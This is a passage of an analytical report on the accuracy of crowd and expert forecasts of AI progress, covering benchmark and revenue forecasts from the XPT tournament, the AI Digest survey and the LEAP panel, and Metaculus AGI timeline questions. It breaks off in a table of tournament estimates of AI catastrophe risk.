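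The same participants who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million and 0.60 million tonnes that year, respectively, but the machines removed 0.01 million. A general habit of underestimating technological change therefore can't explain the AI results.

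Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. The superforecasters' skill at geopolitical questions gave them no visible advantage over experts, and they made larger errors than experts on the AI questions.

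Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, as we would expect when some errors cancel. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The average also combines questions about AI with questions about bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The result is a serious challenge to crowd forecasting in general, but it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the four AI outcomes.

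### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. It recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and every question was optional. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. The group was unusually bullish about AI progress, with half expecting machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

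| Question | Figure shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
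| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

A "no change" forecast repeats the figure shown to respondents. The crowd was closer to the result than this forecast on six of the seven questions, and did worse only on public concern, which barely moved. Beating a "no change" forecast is better evidence of skill than beating an even spread of probability, which was the baseline for the Metaculus crowd's numeric forecasts.

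The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3 with a reported score of about 24%, when the previous best had been 2%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The published median of 40% therefore combines earlier forecasts of roughly 10% with later ones of roughly 50%. If more people had answered before the announcement, the median would have been lower and would have looked like another underestimate of AI progress.

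A separate group of 22 Metaculus forecasters also came close, with a latest estimate of 42.4% for *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* They could revise their answers while the question was open, so their estimate isn't directly comparable with one from a survey that closed in January.

Some of the survey's background figures were already out of date. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they gave 35% as the best Cybench score because they didn't know that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's model o1. The revenue figure relied on OpenAI's sales in August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' combined annualised revenue was probably nearer $6.4 billion.

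A better starting figure would have improved the revenue forecasts, but they would still have been too low. Many respondents who explained their forecasts expected revenue to double or triple each year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, well short of $30.4 billion. On Cybench, some respondents thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might alarm people about cyberattacks. These respondents were forecasting corporate behaviour as much as AI ability, and a chart of past scores contains little information about how companies will behave.

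The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk grades it gave its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both grades rose. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, the median was 30%. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve that question as ambiguous, because OpenAI had replaced its grading system. Epoch AI later counted it as a Yes, since GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard. With only three questions, whether the crowd looks informed depends on this disputed resolution. The average Brier score is 0.141 without the disputed question and 0.258 with it, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

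### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. About once a month, all three groups answer five or six questions, often by giving their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. Experts earn $2,000 a year for taking part, superforecasters earn $1,000 a year and members of the public earn $8 a survey, with extra prizes for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the early surveys, and the median expert spent 44.

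Invited experts with strong views might be more willing to join. Among those who joined, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences and found little change in the results.

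Most LEAP questions are about 2027, 2030 or 2040. A few can be compared with events already:

| Question | Median forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 40.7% by the end of 2025; a reported 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
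| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Work assisted by generative AI in the US at the end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |

The 94%, the 5.7% and the 4% forecast come from Todd, who joined the panel himself in August 2025. His comparison is useful, but some of its figures need care. He puts the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 at 53%, while the 33% comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. He also says his own 32% FrontierMath forecast was for the end of 2026, but the LEAP question was about the first days of 2026, 2028 and 2031. These discrepancies don't change his conclusion that the panel's benchmark forecasts were too low.

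The 94% score on FrontierMath may not count towards the LEAP question. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* notes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The LEAP criteria cover such changes by requiring a test on the problems as they were in April 2025. Models probably score higher on the corrected problems, so scores from before and after the update aren't directly comparable. Even so, the corrections alone can't easily explain a score 19 points above the 2030 median more than four years early.

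LiveCodeBench Pro gives weaker evidence than the percentages suggest because, as a reader of the institute's article pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. A score of 33% means five solved problems, and 14% means about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model with a one-in-five chance on every problem would solve five or more about 16% of the time. The question is also about the best score by any model, and when companies test many models on a short list of problems, the best score will be partly due to luck. Forecasters should allow for that luck, but a later model wouldn't necessarily score 33% on a new set of problems.

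METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the survey gave panelists a current figure of 1.5 hours when it opened on 20 April 2026. Three weeks later, before the survey closed, METR published the result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase from 1.5 hours to that result was most of the growth that experts and superforecasters expected for the whole year, and the result exceeded the public's median forecast.

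The panel again had an outdated starting figure for AI-assisted work. The survey gave the AI-assisted share of working hours as 2%, from an early draft of an economics paper. A later draft implied about 4.1% for the same date. Forecasters who answered 4% were predicting that the share would double. If the later draft is right, the share rose by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. These forecasters underestimated the level but overestimated its growth, so it would be a mistake to count this as another case of underestimated progress.

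### Why early results make forecasters look too cautious

In three of the four comparisons in the LEAP table, the result came in before the forecast's deadline. As with the "when will" questions on Metaculus, checking early turns up mostly underestimates, because no one can tell that a forecast was too high until its deadline.

Todd's revenue comparison has the same problem. He reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the companies had reached $100 billion by July. He also says his own forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion, may be too high, but nobody can score it until the year ends.

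The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because all its questions had the same deadline, which has passed. Its medians were clearly too low on three numeric questions (Cybench, OSWorld and revenue), too high on two, and about right on two. The tournament's forecasts were too low on all four AI measures, but they were made before ChatGPT. Overall, the evidence suggests that crowds have often underestimated AI abilities, by widely varying amounts. The LEAP results will probably look somewhat less one-sided once all the questions have reached their deadlines.

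### Unsolved problems in mathematics

FrontierMath problems have known answers, so solving them is different from solving a problem that no mathematician has solved. In 2024, forecasters had no example of an AI system solving a famous unsolved problem. They could follow FrontierMath scores, but had to judge whether progress on the test would carry over to research.

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 published AI researchers in December 2024. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. About six months later, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. Substantially helping is easier than solving, which may explain some of the difference. A quarter of the LEAP experts said 30% or less, and another quarter 81% or more. Mathematicians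 had solved only one of the seven problems since 2000, without AI, so most of this disagreement must have come from the experts' general views about AI.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd thinks the result is probably right but says formal validation could take several years. If it holds up, the researchers' median was off by about 28 years. As a member of the LEAP panel, Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. He says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new mathematical ideas.

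Surveys of AI researchers haven't always done this badly. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a 2016 survey in which 352 experts predicted when AI would reach a list of milestones. Judged by their 90% ranges, the experts had been wrong about only one. They were nearly sure AI would have mastered the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't. But the article's author came to doubt how impressive this record was after seeing the answers to a second survey in 2022.

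### Why crowds disagree about the same benchmark

AI Digest's respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. About half a year later, LEAP's experts expected 75% by the end of 2030. The best score in the LEAP survey's background notes was 19%, and a steady rise from there to 75% would have reached only about 26% by the end of 2025.

Part of the explanation is that AI Digest's respondents followed AI news closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030. Those who expected such machines earliest also gave higher benchmark forecasts, but they didn't score any better. Epoch AI found that people who expected such machines after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions, by a margin that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). A survey with fewer enthusiasts would have had lower median forecasts, from people who were about as accurate.

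Recent results matter at least as much as who is forecasting. The o3 announcement moved the median FrontierMath forecast by about 40 points in a few weeks, more than the 25 points that separated LEAP's experts from the public. Two crowds forecasting the same benchmark a month apart may therefore have very different evidence.

Forecasters can also extrapolate from the same past scores in different ways. For example, the AI Digest survey reported that the best model on OSWorld scored 12.24% in April 2024 and 24.5% by the end of that year. One forecaster might extrapolate from the rise of 12 percentage points, another from the doubling of the score, and a third from the odds (successes divided by failures), which multiplied by 2.3.

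| What continues at the same pace | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 43% | 61% |
| Growth factor of the score | 69% | 196% |
| Growth factor of the odds | 54% | 80% |

The result for 2025 was 72.6%, closest to the doubling rule. The crowd's median of 60% fell within the range of the three. Todd says he made a similar mistake in his early forecasts because he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points will see the first rise as tiny and expect little further progress.

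The doubling rule can't hold for long, because it leads to impossible scores such as the 196%. Odds avoid this because they can grow without limit while the score approaches 100%. But no scale is correct for every test, and two past scores are too few to tell which one fits. The OSWorld result is also hard to interpret, because the test's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. On FrontierMath, the best score had jumped from 2% to 24% within weeks, and extending that growth on any of the three scales would have predicted a nearly perfect score long before the end of 2025.

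### Do crowds do well when there is a trend?

Epoch AI argues that the AI Digest respondents probably did worse on real-world effects than on benchmarks partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. This is close to saying that crowds are reliable wherever a trend exists. If that were true, we could trust them on benchmarks and revenue and distrust them on everything else.

The individual results don't fit this very well. The two most accurate medians were for RE-Bench, which had only a few recorded scores, and FrontierMath, which was a few weeks old. The largest proportional underestimate was for revenue, where the survey supplied figures going back more than a year. According to those figures, OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024. Another 16 months of growth at that rate gives $18.2 billion. Anthropic's had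 grown from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to an expected $1 billion at the end of 2024, which gives $6.3 billion a year later at the same rate. With xAI's small revenue, the total is about $25 billion. The crowd forecast $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

So anyone could have beaten the 317 respondents on this question by extending the trend in the survey's background notes. That comparison benefits from hindsight, because a trend line requires choosing a starting point, which is much easier once we know the answer. OpenAI's revenue had grown only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August, and someone who extended those two months would have forecast less than $6 billion.

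Fast growth also makes people expect a slowdown. In LEAP's METR question, experts were shown a figure of 1.5 hours, and their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect models to reach eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the two answers together imply that each doubling after 2026 would take between two and a half and a bit over three years. Medians of separate questions don't have to fit together exactly, but a gap this large suggests that many experts expected growth to slow sharply soon after 2026. The median superforecaster said 2028, which implies a milder slowdown, and the median member of the public said 2037.

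There is some reason to expect a slowdown, since no exponential trend lasts forever. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether AI would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older one, and that his own forecasts often fell halfway between. A forecast in the middle is a sensible way to handle two possibilities, though it will be somewhat wrong whichever one happens. Progress then stayed on the faster trend.

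A measured trend helps forecasters get the direction and rough size of a change right. AI Digest's crowd foresaw large gains on every benchmark. Its revenue forecast was only half the true figure, but still more than three times the figure in its background notes. Forecasters must still judge whether the trend will continue, and they may disagree about that even if they agree about every past score.

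### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecaster whose median misses by a wide margin may still have been careful, if they also gave a wide range. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) tested how wide people's ranges are before any answers were known. Carlini, a computer scientist, asked readers of his website for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was about the share of entrants in a programming contest that an AI system would beat. Many people gave narrow ranges in different places, and Carlini found that no possible result would fall inside more than half of them.

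A group's forecasts can show that it is overconfident even before the answer is known. If three people give 90% confidence ranges of 10–30%, 40–60% and 70–90%, at most one range can contain the answer, so the group's confidence is too high. Each person could have guaranteed being right by answering 0–100%. Carlini reports overconfidence on every question.

AI Digest's respondents did better. They could add an 80% range to each numeric forecast, and between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result on every question except revenue, where only 58% did. Their questions ended within about a year, while Carlini's ran for about two to five years. Adding a range was optional, and at most about 40% of those who answered a question gave a valid one, so the people who gave ranges may have been the more careful respondents.

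Overconfident people can still form a crowd with a suitable spread, if the organiser combines whole distributions instead of publishing only a median. The variance of the combined distribution is

$$\text{average variance of each person's forecast} + \text{variance of people's central estimates}$$

Murphy and colleagues split LEAP's answers in this way and found that the two parts are about equal, at 49% and 51%. The standard deviation of a typical expert's own forecast is therefore about 70% of the combined forecast's. On the share of US working hours that AI will assist in 2030, the median expert's middle 50% range ran from 9% to 28%, and the combined range from 7% to 35%. They warn that combining well-calibrated forecasts like this makes the result too wide. When individuals are overconfident, the extra width may be about right, but it helps little on a question where almost everyone's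 range is too low.

### Many questions about one field

More than a dozen AI forecasts from the three projects have been scored or overtaken by results, but the questions are closely related, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. Epoch AI notes that models that do well on coding tests also tend to do well on FrontierMath and OSWorld. Binksmith and colleagues found that people's answers to most of the survey's questions were positively correlated, so someone who was too low on one was often too low on others.

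The formula for correlated forecasters also applies to correlated questions. If the errors on AI Digest's five benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, the five would count as about 1.7 independent tests. Adding LEAP's benchmark questions would help only a little, because they cover many of the same skills and some of the same months. A single advance in training methods can raise scores on all of these benchmarks.

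Fast progress makes it hard to say who forecasts AI best. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. He also ranks *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI develops extremely fast, among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70–90% as quickly as it described. *AI 2027* even underestimated the largest AI company's revenue, forecasting $38 billion for September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. But someone who understands AI well and someone who always predicts fast progress will get similar scores until progress slows.

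## Crowd estimates of when general AI will arrive

Forecasts of benchmark scores resolve within a few years, but forecasts of general AI may stay open much longer. In August 2025, Metaculus' two long-running questions about general AI had closing dates around the year 2200. A user opened the older one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), in January 2020. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) followed seven months later and has harder conditions. People often call them the weak question and the strong question. An early version of the weak question had "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title, so an old quotation of Metaculus' "AGI date" may refer to either.

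### What would have to happen

Each question has four conditions, and one unified system must meet all of them. A chatbot and a separate game-playing program wouldn't count together.

| Question | What the system must do | Where things stand |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Converse in text well enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots | The contest ended in 2019, so someone must decide what counts as equivalent |
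| Weak | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Models score at about this level |
| Weak | Beat three-quarters of students on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages | Models can do this, but nobody outside the companies can check which exams they trained on |
| Weak | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after at most 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration by a general system |
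| Strong | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it | No accepted demonstration |
| Strong | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using a robot | Beyond current systems, as far as anyone has shown |
| Strong | Average 90% on MMLU, the exam questions from the 2022 tournament | Models can do this |
| Strong | Solve interview-level programming problems from a test called APPS at the first attempt | Models probably can, but companies now report newer tests |

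Of the eight conditions, only the model car clearly requires an ability that AI systems lack. Several others depend on someone organising the test, and an AI company gains little from testing its best model on a 1980s video game to settle a forecasting question. The judges also have some discretion. The strong question's text, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, accepts a single demonstration or a "sufficiently similar" one. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the early version of the weak question, also accepted a statement by the developers, and left disputes to the question's author and two experts.

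The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that the strong definition is both too strict and too loose. An AI system could do most office work but fail to meet the definition because robots still can't build the car. Another could meet all four conditions but be unable to manage a long project or have a new scientific idea, because none of them tests for either.

On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was September 2027, and the median time from then until the first superintelligent AI was 28 months. Together these put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for the "first general AI system". The comparison is rough, because far fewer people had answered the question about superintelligence (357, against about 1,900). The order is odd, but it could make sense if forecasters expect a superintelligent system that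 nobody has yet connected to a capable robot.

### The medians since 2020

The table gives the median for each question and, where available, the dates by which the crowd put the probability at 25% and 75%. The early figures come from The Decoder, 80,000 Hours and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). Those from August 2025 onwards come from dated copies of Metaculus' pages.

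| Date of forecast | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | About 2070 |
| Around mid-2022 | October 2042 | – |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| Early 2025 | – | About 2031 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | July 2032 (November 2027 to December 2041) |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
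| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

Most of the fall in the early dates happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so ChatGPT does not explain it. By the end of October, the weak median had dropped by 22 years and the strong one by about 30. The later declines, to July 2023 and early 2025, were about two years and nine years.

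GPT-5 had little immediate effect either. The weak median on Metaculus was 2 May 2027 three weeks before OpenAI announced the model and 19 April 2027 three weeks after. It then drifted later for most of a year. Both medians shifted to much earlier dates between July and October 2026, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result and, as Todd reports, AI solved hundreds of other open problems in mathematics. These results are a plausible cause, though none of the eight conditions involves research mathematics.

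### Why the median moved

A median can change because forecasters changed their minds about AI, because different people are forecasting, because someone edited the question, or simply because time has passed. The medians alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

Changes in who is forecasting could shift the crowd estimate a lot. Under the weighting formula given earlier, the newest 57 of 1,800 forecasts carry about half the total weight. Roughly 125 people joined the weak question between August 2025 and October 2026, more than enough to dominate the estimate if few earlier participants updated. Old forecasts also stay in the calculation for a long time, because by default a forecast is withdrawn after 10% of the question's lifetime, which is 18 years for a question open until 2200.

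Recalculating the medians using only people who forecast both before and after a move would show how much this matters. The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar comparison for a different question on its LEAP panel, which asked people to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 participants who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

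A stable group can also change its mind quickly. Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with a strong record on shorter questions, published AGI forecasts in late 2022 and again in January 2023 with nearly the same members. The first gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042, and interpolating between the dates in the second gives about 50% by then. This is a rise of about 18 percentage points in a few months, though the team called its earlier figures "a bit lower". It attributed the change to spending more time on the arguments, gaining experience with the latest systems, and relying less on general rules about how often new things happen.

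The effect of edits is harder to estimate. At some point, a remark about SAT exams in the training data was removed from the weak question. Removing a condition that nobody can verify should make the expected date earlier even if beliefs about AI stay the same, but without the date of the edit we can't match it to a change in the forecast.

The passage of time alone should have moved the median later. In August 2025, the crowd gave roughly a one-in-three chance that a system would meet the weak question's criteria before 20 June 2026. When none had by that day, a forecaster who had learned nothing else should have discarded that third of the probability and rescaled the rest, which moves the median to about the end of 2028 or later. The actual Metaculus median was June 2028. So although the date moved 14 months later, forecasters had probably come to expect faster AI progress, or had not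 fully allowed for the time that had passed.

### Reading the whole curve

The date November 2030 summarizes a wide range of possible arrival times for general AI. The forecast gives a 25% chance that it comes before late March 2028 and a 25% chance that it comes after October 2036. Even the most likely year gets only a modest share of the probability, so the date is not a prediction that general AI will arrive in that particular month.

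Probabilities for a fixed date are easier to compare over time than medians. Interpolating between the quartiles of the strong question gives these chances of general AI by the end of 2032:

- 51% in August 2025
- 48% in October 2025
- 49% in June 2026
- 59% in October 2026

The median moved forward by more than two years between the last two forecasts, but the probability rose by only ten percentage points. When the cumulative probability curve is nearly flat around the median, a small change of opinion moves the median a long way.

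The far end of the curve includes the possibility that general AI never arrives. In August 2025, 2.3% of the probability on the weak question lay beyond 2200. That 2.3% makes the median only about three weeks later, but it adds at least four years to the average date, because those outcomes are more than 170 years away. Platforms that publish an average therefore show later dates. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the strong question that runs only to 2100, shows an "expected" date in 2036.

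Samotsvety's summary can mislead in a similar way. It gives 2164 as the average year by which AGI is 90% likely, but that average covers only six of the eight members. The other two had no such year because they thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI altogether.

In October 2026, the weak question's curve placed a quarter of its probability before 23 September, which was already more than a month in the past. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing system qualified and that Metaculus would eventually backdate the resolution. Others may not have updated their forecasts for a long time. A reader who is sure that no existing system qualifies can remove this quarter, which moves the median from September 2027 to some time in 2028.

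### Why other groups give later dates

In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050, about 17 years later than Metaculus' strong question at the time. LEAP's question defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as the human labour. This definition doesn't require a robot and is probably closer to what most readers mean by "AGI" than assembling a model car is. It also demands much more breadth.

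The experts' date is also conditional on more than half of the LEAP panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. On that assumption, they gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the chance reaches 50% only around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two separate answers. Metaculus' median already allows for general AI never arriving, so the comparable gap is about 24 years rather than about 17. Metaculus' June curve gave about a 70% chance by 2039, compared with LEAP's 20%.

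So conditioning makes the gap look smaller than it is, and the explanation must be the definition, the participants or how the organisers asked the question. The best evidence on participants comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its participants forecast when a system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve the APPS programming problems and learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to Hadshar, these criteria were harder than those of Metaculus' weak question but easier than those of its strong one.

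Differences in definition can't explain the whole gap between the tournament's forecasts and Metaculus'. Those differences alone should have put the tournament's answer between Metaculus' two medians on the day the tournament ended, 2028 and 2040. The median superforecaster said 2060, which leaves at least 20 years unexplained, and the nine AI experts who answered gave a median of 2046, which leaves at least six. 80,000 Hours treats the tournament's definition as the same as the strong question's, which makes the disagreement look smaller than it was.

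These forecasts may differ because different kinds of people made them. People who choose to forecast AGI on Metaculus are probably unusually interested in AI, as 80,000 Hours points out, and the same is true of Samotsvety. Its eight members had forecast well on geopolitics, like the tournament's superforecasters, but had studied AI much more closely. In January 2023 their individual median dates for AGI ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041. They were forecasting a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a well-informed person with access to experts, and were told to follow the spirit of this definition rather than its letter.

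We can't tell whether the AI enthusiasts knew more or were self-selected for expecting AI soon. Discussion during the tournament didn't settle it either. The spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' dates grew by 35%.

Forecasts also depend heavily on how AI is defined, even when the same people make them. The superforecasters who gave a 50% chance of the tournament's "advanced AI" by 2060 later gave a median 13% chance, by 2070, of AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world as much. Their median for AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year was 3.8%. Some of this difference reflects careless answers, since the follow-up survey didn't reward accuracy. For example, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years.

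The phrasing of the question also matters. Sarma and colleagues report that in surveys of AI researchers, framing the same definition differently moved the median forecast by 10 to 15 years. The framing, the definition or the choice of participants could each explain most or all of the 17-year gap between LEAP and Metaculus. We can't tell how much each contributes, because LEAP's definition is neither strictly harder nor strictly easier than Metaculus's. An organiser could find out by giving both definitions to both groups in random order.

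### What large revisions tell us

Forecasts that keep moving in one direction look suspicious. If forecasters can tell which way their estimate will move next, they should move it now. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of general AI by 2035, but thinks there is an even chance that next year's models will raise it to 60%, and that it will otherwise stay where it is. The right forecast today is 50%. In general, if *pₜ* is the probability at time *t* of an event by a fixed date, then a well-formed forecast satisfies

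$$p_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p_{t+1} \mid \text{what the forecaster knows at } t\,\right]$$

This rule applies to probabilities, not to median dates. In the earlier example, an event is equally likely at any time in the next 20 years, so the median is ten years away. If the event hasn't happened after five years, the median is seven and a half years away, which is two and a half years later than the original date. The median predictably moves later for as long as the event doesn't happen. The fall from about 2070 to 2031 is more striking because it went against this drift.

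FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks the published dates of well-known forecasters. From 2023 to 2025, most moved their dates earlier, though nearly all who revised during 2025 moved them later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. FutureSearch's author cites the rule against predictable updates but admits to having a good idea of which way the next one will go. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi makes a similar complaint about forecasters who shortened their timelines in late 2026 after a METR report, because he thinks the evidence had been public for months.

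A proper test would need many questions with fixed dates, fixed wording and the same participants throughout. It could first check whether upward moves tend to follow upward moves, which would mean that forecasters react too slowly. It could then check the total amount of movement. If each change is unpredictable, the squared changes from a starting probability *p₀* until the answer is known should add up, on average, to

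$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = p_0(1-p_0)$$

The squared changes in a forecast that starts at 30% should therefore add up to 0.21 on average. A swing from 30% to 60% and back adds 0.18 to the total without bringing the forecast any closer to an answer. If a crowd's total were well above the expected figure across hundreds of questions, the crowd would be overreacting to news.

We have only one history of forecasts about general AI, and it could be extreme by chance. If a rational forecaster starts at 5%, the chance that their forecast ever reaches 50% is at most one in ten, because otherwise the average of their later forecasts would exceed 5%. A large rise should therefore make us doubt the early forecast, but among many technologies, some will have such a rise even if everyone forecasts perfectly. We are also more likely to study AI forecasts because they moved so much.

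### What the estimates are good for

Supporters of these questions can fairly say that the forecasts condense a lot of reading into one number. The crowd had already brought its dates forward sharply before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. Scored forecasts of AI benchmark results have mostly been too low, which gives some indirect support to groups that expect fast progress. Sarma and colleagues add that surveys, markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they consider this agreement between independent methods stronger evidence than any single method.

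But the methods aren't very independent. One reason the XPT teams gave for expecting advanced AI soon was that other forecasts had recently moved earlier. If each group updates partly because the others did, a single piece of evidence can move several forecasts.

The crowd's reaction to news is also uneven. In the first months of 2026, the forecasters in FutureSearch's comparison moved their estimates earlier, but the strong median changed little. It was September 2032 in March and February 2033 in June. Participants have little reason to update quickly, because if the question resolved in 2030, about 94% of its scheduled life would be scored as zero.

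The larger problem is that neither question has resolved, so the crowd has no track record on this subject. We can check parts of the old forecasts as dates pass. In July 2023, the crowd gave weakly general AI about a 50% chance of arriving by January 2026, and no system had qualified by then. But a 50% forecast is never far wrong, and a system might have qualified if someone had run the right tests. Checking forecasts from other months would add little, because they all concern the same event.

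Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use such forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, just as defence planners prepare for wars they consider unlikely. For that purpose, the early part of the curve matters more than the median. Metaculus' crowd gives a 25% chance of general AI arriving by March 2028, while LEAP's experts give about a 20% chance of their version arriving by 2039. A government would have less than two years to prepare if it relied on the Metaculus forecast, but more than a decade if it relied on LEAP's.

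## Probabilities of AI catastrophe and whether they can be checked

A government preparing for general AI also has to judge how dangerous the AI might be. Forecasters have usually estimated this danger as the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. The best-documented estimates come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants underestimated AI test scores.

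### What the tournament's participants estimated

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar gives the median estimates of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
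| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
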